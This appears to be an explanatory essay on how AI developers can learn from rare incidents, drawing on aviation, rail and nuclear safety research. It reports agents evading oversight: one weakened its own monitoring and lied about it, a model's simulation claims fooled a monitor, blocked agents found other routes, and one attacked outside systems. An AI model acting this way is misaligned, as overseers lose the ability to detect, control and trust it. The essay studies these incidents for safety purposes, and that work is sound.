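The reruns were imperfect. Each began partway through a transcript, so the model had already seen many steps of harmful behaviour and may have been more likely to continue it. Inserted text can also have side effects. When Anthropic added a neutral sentence to the research model's reasoning, the model stopped in 14% of reruns, compared with 5.5% without the sentence.

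Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. In March and colleagues' terms, their disagreement made the learning less reliable, but pretending to agree would not have made it more valid. Anthropic also arranged for METR to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and staff.

### Turning incidents into rules

Understanding an incident is useful only if it helps prevent others. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that tries to do this automatically for AI agents. A developer writes rules in ordinary language that describe what counts as an incident and how to repair the damage. After each relevant action, the agent checks whether an incident has occurred. If one has, the agent repairs what it can, abandons the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

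For example, a simulated household robot pours coffee over a television that is on. Under AIR, the robot turns off the television, cleans up the coffee, and adds a rule against plans that would create the same hazard.

To measure whether incidents recurred, Xiao and colleagues gave three agents the same risky tasks in three successive rounds. They let AIR add or improve blocking rules after each incident.

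| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Blocking rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browsing | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The coding agent needed only nine rules to prevent 54 incidents, about six per rule. This is encouraging evidence that one incident can help prevent related ones. But every round used the same tasks, and many of the coding tasks closely resembled one another. The experiment shows that AIR can stop familiar incidents from recurring, but it doesn't show how well its rules would work on new kinds of incidents.

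A system can also prevent incidents by blocking too much. AIR wrongly flagged none of 85 safe tasks as incidents, although the browsing agent completed only eight of its 35. The count of false flags covers only mistaken reports that an incident had already happened, so it doesn't measure how often AIR's new rules might block safe plans.

It is hard to decide how broad a rule should be. When Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write rules for detecting incidents, some were too specific, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which could miss other dangerous objects. Others were too vague, such as the rule that a microwave may cause a fire, which could raise false alarms about ordinary cooking. The medicine assistant's developer faces the same choice, since a rule could cover only cases involving two children and Spanish, or it could refuse any question about more than one person.

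AIR also can't detect a kind of incident until someone has described it. In the main experiments, the researchers wrote the detection rules from lists of the dangers in each set of tasks. The agent would not be able to learn from an unusual failure that fits none of the rules.

### Practising on models with known faults

Developers can rarely check their explanation of a natural incident against the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model with a fault they have chosen and testing whether auditors find it, as Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did with three Claude models trained to sabotage Anthropic.

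A developer could use the same idea to test its investigators. Suppose it builds 20 models, each with a different planted fault, and gives the investigators one bad transcript from each. If they identify the correct fault in 12 cases, the developer has reason to doubt their next confident explanation. Adding some models without planted faults would show how often the investigators find a cause that isn't there.

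Researchers can also use faulty models to check their tests. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of another 2026 incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested carried out the attack. That result alone could mean either that the models were unwilling to attack or that the simulation could not provoke an attack.

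Anthropic therefore also ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat at tasks. This version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the simulation could detect at least one model that would do so. The result also supports Anthropic's suspicion that rewarding cheating during training contributes to such incidents. But the fault was strong, and a test that detects it might miss a weaker or better-hidden one.

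### How one incident can mislead

Once people know how an incident ended, earlier signs look more important than they did at the time. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and training for one included tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other version, partly because staff found it more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, but it looked like a warning after the incidents.

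Anthropic left a few early alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's training, which it now considers a mistake. To test the effect of extra alignment training, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and added more alignment tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released one. The experiment doesn't show exactly how much leaving out the early tasks affected the model's reasoning, because the new version practised a broad set of tasks, not necessarily the ones left out. Anthropic still hasn't found a definite root cause.

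Investigators can also settle too early on an explanation that happens to fit. Ellis (2005) points out that lessons from past events can be irrelevant, invalid or misleading, and lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among the dangers. Reruns offer some protection if investigators decide beforehand which result would count against their explanation. If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken the internet for a simulation, better evidence should have changed its actions, but for the most part it didn't.

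Some incidents are impossible to restore fully. In the research model's case, the original target machine had shut down automatically during the run. The model then reached outside systems that belonged to other people, so Anthropic could not reasonably let it attack them again. A simulation can replace such systems, but it may leave out the detail that caused the failure. AIR has a similar problem with repairs, since an agent can't restore a deleted file if nobody kept a copy.

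Developers can rerun only the incidents they have noticed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a group of transcripts from runs with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe.

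A model's explanation for its behaviour can also keep monitoring software from detecting an incident. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which claimed that the model was in a simulation, and about 50% when it could not.

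## How aviation, nuclear power and other fields learn when accidents are rare

Airlines, railways and nuclear plants had to learn from rare failures long before AI developers did. In 2001, the French physician and safety researcher René Amalberti wrote about systems that have roughly one disaster in every ten million events, such as flights, in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*. He argued that the methods that had made these systems so safe would do little to make them safer.

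### Amalberti's argument and the evidence for it

In a less safe system, an accident usually follows a serious breakdown or mistake, which people can look for and prevent. According to Amalberti, a very safe system has few of these left, and its remaining accidents come from combinations of events, none of which could cause even a serious incident by itself. Someone reading reports of these events one at a time would be unlikely to see a disaster coming. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) adds that the few remaining accidents have little in common, so people learn less from each one.

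More rules may not help either. Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, argues that staff who always follow procedures rarely face difficult situations, so they get worse at handling them. His *Patient Safety, Present and Future* (2016) expresses the idea as a sum:

total safety = safety from rules + safety from people's ability to handle surprises

He believes that large increases in the first part always reduce the second. Amalberti's *Approaches to Safety* points out that breaking rules becomes normal when there are too many to obey.

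Amalberti's argument is plausible, but he offers little evidence that safety has a limit. His 2016 talk includes a chart that places aviation and nuclear power next to a line marked "No system beyond this point". The line shows how safe the safest industries are, but not whether they could become safer. The units also vary, with civil aviation accidents counted per departure and military ones per flight hour. In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (2005), Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues rely more on the ranking of industries than on the exact figures.

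Norway's railways are very safe, yet there was no obvious limit to how much safer they could become. Elvik and Voll estimate that accidents per train kilometre fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011, and that most types of accident became 3% to 5% rarer each year. The accident rate rose in 2010 and 2011, but that could have been chance.

There is better evidence that safety rules can have serious downsides. Amalberti and colleagues describe how restrictions on blood donors cut the risk of transmitting HIV and hepatitis about tenfold, but also greatly reduced the number of donors, which made it more likely that a badly injured patient would go without blood. An AI developer faces a similar tradeoff when it makes a model refuse more requests.

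### Replacing accidents with earlier signals

Elvik and Voll count 23 fatal train accidents in Norway in 50 years, excluding accidents at level crossings and those involving trespassers. The accidents killed 81 people, 46 of them in just two accidents. By 2011 the expected number was 0.171 a year, or about one every six years. Confirming that a new measure had halved the rate of any rare failure would take about 36 expected failures before the change. At 0.171 accidents a year, the railway would need about 210 years of records before the change and 210 years after it.

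Safety-critical industries therefore collect reports of events that stop short of an accident. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially since 1976. The reports go to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, which gives them a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

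Airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. This can reveal problems that pilots didn't notice or report, and it shows how often each sign occurs per flight. But someone still has to decide which signs to look for.

The nuclear industry learned the value of near misses after neglecting one. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood their instruments reduced the emergency cooling, but they noticed the valve in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted. Amalberti and colleagues say that fear of another such accident overcame the industry's objections to a robust system for reporting near misses.

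In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to study accident precursors, events that could have led to severe damage to a reactor core. The programme estimates how likely that damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose a plant has normal cooling and two backup pumps, and each pump fails once in 1,000 times when needed. One day the normal cooling stops and the first pump fails to start, but the second pump works and nothing is damaged. Only the second pump was left to prevent an accident, and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the event has a conditional accident probability of 1 in 1,000. If both pumps had been available and their failures were independent, the probability would have been 1 in a million. The commission's threshold is 1 in a million for a precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a significant precursor.

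Regulators can add these probabilities. If a group of plants has three events at 0.001 and 40 at 0.00001 in a year, the total is 0.0034, equivalent to one accident in about 300 years. The three serious events make up 7% of the count but 88% of the total. A regulator can therefore see whether risk is rising or falling without waiting for a meltdown.

The calculated conditional probability depends on the estimate for the last barrier. If the mistake that disabled the first pump also left the second with a 10% chance of failing, the true probability was 100 times the calculated one. The calculation can also leave out an interaction that nobody expected. DNV's *Why major accidents are not due to random failures* describes an aviation accident caused by a conflict between air traffic control and an automatic collision-avoidance system. The system had been added as an extra barrier, but it made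 flying less safe in that situation.

### When more reports could mean more danger or less

Incident counts can be hard to interpret when incidents aren't weighted. Staff on Norway's railways reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, ranging from burnt-out light bulbs and cracked windows to trains passing red signals. Elvik and Voll considered whether the railways had become more dangerous, staff had become better at spotting hazards, or staff had become more willing to report them. The number of accidents stayed low, which counts against the first explanation, but Elvik and Voll couldn't decide between the other two.

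Even the reports about red signals varied greatly in importance. There were nearly 700 a year, but the most common cause was a faulty signal on a clear track. In other cases, a train entered a section that another train might occupy, but automatic braking, traffic controllers and cutting the power could all still prevent a collision. Thousands of trains passed red signals after a fatal collision in 2000, and none hit another train.

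A precursor calculation would give almost no weight to the faulty signals and most of the weight to cases where few barriers remained. The medicine assistant's developer could weight its reports in a similar way. If a final filter misses one wrong dose in 1,000, each wrong dose it catches counts as about 0.001 of a harmful one. A fault that sends 5,000 wrong doses a year to the filter would then result in about five reaching parents. A fault that sends 50 a year straight to parents is worse, even though it produces a hundredth as many reports.

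### Whether small accidents predict large ones

People who collect reports of minor events assume that these events are related to disasters. The best-known version of this idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for a US insurance company. In 1931, he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Critics point out that nobody has been able to examine the records behind the ratio, and that one ratio is unlikely to fit both paper cuts and gas explosions.

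The ratio of small to large accidents doesn't show whether they share causes, though people often confuse the two ideas. An office could prevent hundreds of paper cuts without making a fire any less likely, even if its records happened to match the ratio. But if gas leaks usually disperse and occasionally explode, preventing leaks will prevent explosions, whatever the ratio.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, argue that there is little or no good evidence that minor incidents and serious accidents share causes. They review industries whose rates of minor injuries have stopped falling and which occasionally have a large, surprising accident. In Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, lower rates of reported incidents went with higher rates of death (a correlation of −0.82). They also cite a study which found that passengers were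 more likely to die on airlines that reported fewer incidents.

These correlations don't show that preventing small accidents makes large ones more likely, because a company can hide a sprained wrist more easily than a death. If badly run companies hide more injuries and also have more deaths, the correlation will be negative even if both kinds of accident have the same causes. The figures are therefore strong evidence against ranking companies by reported incidents, but weaker evidence against learning from the incidents themselves.

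One study that Dekker and Pitzer cite gives more support than they suggest to the idea that near misses and serious accidents share causes. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf sorted reports from British railways into 21 kinds of cause. Only three kinds made up significantly different shares of the causes of injuries and deaths, damage, and near misses. Wright and van der Schaaf took this as qualified support for the idea. The support is qualified because a small sample can easily miss a real difference, and two events can both count as "poor communication" without having much else in common.

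### Why few injuries can precede a disaster

Two accidents involving the oil company BP show that a good injury record can be misleading. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in 2010. According to Dekker and Pitzer, the company had reported high levels of safety before both disasters, measured by the absence of injuries and incidents. The rig had supposedly gone six years without an injury or incident.

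Many companies judge their safety by the number of lost-time accidents, those that cause someone to miss work, per million hours worked, according to Icsi's *Preventing serious injuries fatalities technological accidents* (2019). Suppose a plant has 500 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year, a million hours in total. Better footwear and handrails reduce its lost-time accidents from four a year to two, while neglected valves double the chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 a year to one in 500. The reported rate will fall by half and will almost certainly stay low until there is an explosion.

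Rewards can make incident counts even less useful. Dekker and Pitzer cite a US government review in which experts and industry officials warned that rewarding workers for low injury rates may discourage them from reporting injuries. An AI company that paid teams bonuses for few incidents would run the same risk.

BP's two disasters show that a company with a low injury rate can still have a large accident. Estimating how often this happens would also require counting the companies with equally low rates that never had a disaster.

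### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Sidney Dekker thinks that in very safe systems, warning signs often look like normal work. His *Why we need new accident models* examines Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after part of its tail control system failed. A nut moved up and down a large screw to adjust the tail. Without enough grease, the screw wore away the nut's thread until the thread no longer held.

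When the first aircraft of this family entered service in the 1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. The airline had extended the interval to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996, it switched to every eight months, or about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Each change seemed reasonable and broke no rules, and the aircraft kept landing safely.

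Failing to check the part after 2,500 hours might once have counted as an incident, but by 1996 it was normal. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, from a lift, through openings barely large enough for a hand. They had no reason to report such routine conditions. Dekker concludes that better incident reporting would not have helped and doubts that it can make very safe systems much safer.

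The case supports a narrower argument for measuring safety margins during normal operation, as airlines do when they analyse flight data. Incident reports would probably have missed the problem, but mechanics were already measuring the wear directly. At the last check, in 1997, the wear was exactly at the permitted limit. A repeat measurement gave a better result, and the airline returned the aircraft to service without replacing the part. Nobody was required to record the measurements over time, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in them. Recording them across the fleet could have shown how quickly the parts were wearing out.

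The comparable measurement for an AI agent might be how often people approve its actions without reading them, or how many systems it can change without permission. Either could increase gradually for a year without causing an incident.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, are more optimistic than Amalberti about foreseeing disasters. They argue that people in the organisations responsible usually knew about the hazards but did not act on them, as with the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If so, organisations may gain more from acting on known warnings than from finding new ones. But hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. To judge whether someone should have acted, investigators would also need to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

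### Whether organisations learn from near misses

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied the organisations that have launched rockets into orbit since 1957. They estimated how each organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. This is discouraging for a developer whose system seldom fails, because more successes are a poor substitute for failures.

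*Learning from Complexity* (2002), a study of US airlines from 1983 to 1997 by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes led airlines to investigate more deeply instead of settling for simple explanations such as pilot error. This offers some hope to AI developers, whose remaining failures are varied as well as rare. However, the benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology, which suggests that developers of general-purpose AI could gain from sharing their incidents.

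Near misses are hard to learn from because people often treat them as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. People judged the lucky manager almost as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one who failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who did not, apparently because they felt safer when nothing bad had happened.

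Real airlines showed a pattern similar to the one in the experiments. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed data from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They didn't improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger. The study is observational, so other changes may explain part of the result.

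A long period without accidents can also make people lax about the precautions that prevented them. Elvik and Voll describe a Norwegian rail yard that had operated for nearly forty years without a serious accident. Staff were supposed to apply the parking brake to any train that stood there for more than four hours, but nobody at the yard knew about the rule. In 2010, an operator released a different brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to Oslo's harbour.

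*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* predicts something similar for people who use AI. Every satisfactory answer can increase their trust, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. Users of the medicine assistant, for example, may stop checking the bottle after 50 correct doses. The paper illustrates the effect with a schematic graph but doesn't measure it.

Developers can counter this by judging a near miss on what could have happened. A team might discuss an incident before learning how it ended, or imagine that the last barrier had failed. If the team would have stopped the release in that case, the barrier having worked once is weak evidence for going ahead.

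### Can careful organisations avoid disasters?

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to have fewer accidents than their work should produce. This work became known as high-reliability theory. Amalberti's 2016 talk lists five habits that, according to the theory, explain their success: constant attention to possible failure, suspicion of simple explanations, close attention to daily operations, preparation for recovery, and deference to whoever has the most expertise.

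The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that a system will eventually have accidents, however well people run it, if its parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that problems spread before anyone can understand them. Perrow accepted that good management could prevent many other kinds of accident.

Perrow later drew support from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan's history of US nuclear weapons. The weapons' safety record looked excellent, but Sagan found many near misses, including some that the organisations in charge had played down or treated as proof that their safeguards worked. A good record may therefore be partly due to luck. Perrow's theory is also hard to test because it doesn't predict how soon an accident will happen, so its supporters can explain a long safe period as easily as a disaster.

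Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks both sides leave out too much. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises their narrow definitions and unclear concepts, and argues that they confuse reliability with safety. A reliable component does what its designers specified, which may still be dangerous. If a parent enters a child's weight as 30 pounds instead of 20, the medicine assistant could follow its specification perfectly and still recommend too much, so making it more reliable would not prevent the overdose.

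Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, proposes studying what goes right. He calls this approach Safety-II and the traditional focus on failures Safety-I. He thinks success and failure both come from the ways people adapt to changing conditions. If a task fails once in 10,000 times, investigators who look only at the failure therefore ignore the 9,999 successes, which are nearly all the evidence about how the work gets done.

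Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, rejects Hollnagel's account of traditional safety work, which he calls Safety-I. She says she doesn't recognise it from her 40 years in safety engineering, except perhaps in a very few unsophisticated organisations. She also accuses him of confusing product and system safety with workplace safety. In her own approach, engineers start with the harm they want to prevent, then design the system to eliminate or control the hazard. In *Safety-III* (2026), she says many industries, particularly aviation, have used this approach to cut accident rates significantly. It is hard to tell how much of aviation's improvement came from this approach, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

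Hollnagel's approach would have the medicine assistant's developer study successful conversations about two children. The developer might find that the assistant almost always gets the doses right when it repeats each child's name and weight, and could then have it always do so. This would work only if the successful conversations contained a clue to the rare failure.

Leveson's approach would start with the hazard that one child receives another's dose. The developer could allow only one child per conversation, or show the child's name and weight beside every dose and ask the parent to confirm them. The developer could take either measure without having seen a swap or understanding its cause. But someone has to think of the hazard, and restricting the assistant makes it less useful. The approaches can also be combined. For example, studying ordinary conversations would show whether parents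 read the confirmation before accepting it.

### Evidence that expires when the model changes

Aviation's methods work partly because aircraft change slowly. An aircraft model can fly for decades, so a report from its second year may still help in its twentieth. Amalberti's 2016 talk roughly estimates that half of professional knowledge is out of date after 2.9 years in software, 5.5 in healthcare, 13 in civil aviation and 17 in nuclear power, with a question mark beside the last figure. If knowledge keeps fading at those rates, about 59% of aviation knowledge will still hold after ten years, compared with 9% in software.

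The talk also estimates that a typical improvement in a complex field takes ten years: two to see the problem, two to find local solutions, three for official bodies to endorse one, and three for it to spread. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic alone released at least six new models. If the AI industry followed the same ten-year process, its advice would be about models that were no longer in use.

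A simple calculation shows how replacement limits the evidence a developer can accumulate. Suppose the medicine assistant has ten million conversations a day and the developer replaces its model every two months. Each model then has about 600 million conversations. If a safe conversation with one model is worth half as much as evidence about the next, a quarter as much about the one after that, and so on, the total can never exceed

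600 million × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 1.2 billion

By the rule of three, 1.2 billion conversations without a certain failure would put its rate below about one in 400 million. If the developer had kept one model for ten years, it would have 36.5 billion conversations, and the upper limit would be about one in 12 billion. Nobody knows whether one half is the right discount factor, but it should be closer to one for a small update and closer to zero for a model that works in a new way or does much harder jobs.

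Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of giving too much weight to a system's record in a different aircraft. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker as sufficient evidence for using it in the new airliner. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year.

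Records of failures can stay useful for longer than records of success. Once someone discovers the swapped doses, the developer can test every later model for the same error. A billion safe conversations with the old model don't provide a comparable test for the new one. Developers who often replace their models therefore have another reason to save detailed accounts of failures and near misses, including the settings and files needed to run them again.

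### Other differences between aircraft and AI

Amalberti and colleagues think the safest fields make the people doing the work interchangeable. Passengers rarely care which pilot flies their plane, but patients often choose a particular surgeon. Among healthy patients, anaesthesia kills close to one in a million, and surgery nearer to one in 10,000. Some of that difference exists because surgery is more dangerous in itself, so it doesn't show how much making people interchangeable helps.

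Copies of an AI model are even more alike than trained pilots. But Amalberti and colleagues say that this degree of standardisation also requires stable conditions, which emergency surgery and intensive care often lack. Conditions are even less stable for a general-purpose assistant, because people can ask it for anything. An assistant limited to common medicines and one child at a time would be much closer to aviation, where airlines also limit the conditions they operate in by cancelling flights in dangerous weather.

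AI developers have some advantages over other fields. They can rerun many incidents and send a correction to every user within hours, whereas an airline has to take each aircraft out of service to fix it. But a bad correction can spread just as quickly, and identical copies of a model can all make the same mistake.

Precursor calculations are also harder to apply when a system can work around its barriers. A backup pump has much the same chance of failing whether or not the normal cooling has stopped, whereas an AI agent whose command is blocked may try another route, as several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have. A filter's record of stopping 999 of 1,000 ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that it will stop an agent that has already found out how it works. The developer would have to estimate the filter's chance of failing separately for agents that keep trying.

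Independent investigation should transfer to AI more easily. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no past regulatory decisions to defend. It can demand evidence, and it publishes its findings for the whole industry. METR has investigated some of Anthropic's incidents independently, but at Anthropic's invitation. A company could choose not to invite investigators after its most embarrassing incident, which might be the one other developers most need to understand.

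### Whether AI laws collect near misses

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover an unlawful decision that injures nobody, but the definition still excludes most near misses.

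California's SB 53 also doesn't require developers to report most near misses. It does cover a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident.

Several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 would probably fall below these thresholds. Mythos Preview injured nobody when it stopped other researchers' evaluations or posted a staff member's material online. The OpenAI agent that weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied it comes closest to California's exception, but a company could reasonably argue that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. A wrong dose that a parent caught in time wouldn't meet either law's threshold.

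The thresholds are therefore too high to collect near misses, but lowering them might not be the best fix. Amalberti and colleagues report that hospital staff in Florida disclosed fewer adverse events after voters opened the hospitals' quality data to the public. If every near miss could lead to a fine or a headline, AI companies would have a reason to define near misses narrowly or look less hard for them. Aviation partly avoids this problem by keeping confidential reports separate from enforcement, while still requiring public investigation of accidents.

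Companies can also learn more from their own near misses by doing more than updating evaluations. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to examine themselves critically after safety violations and near misses, and to give safety staff senior positions.

A confidential reporting system for AI would need a body like NASA that could receive reports from both staff and companies without punishing the people who sent them. It would also need to record exposure and estimate how many barriers were left. Otherwise it could end up like Norway's railways, where there were six times as many reports but it was unclear whether safety had improved. Some reports would describe weaknesses that attackers could use, so the body would have to decide what to share with other developers before the model's maker had fixed them.
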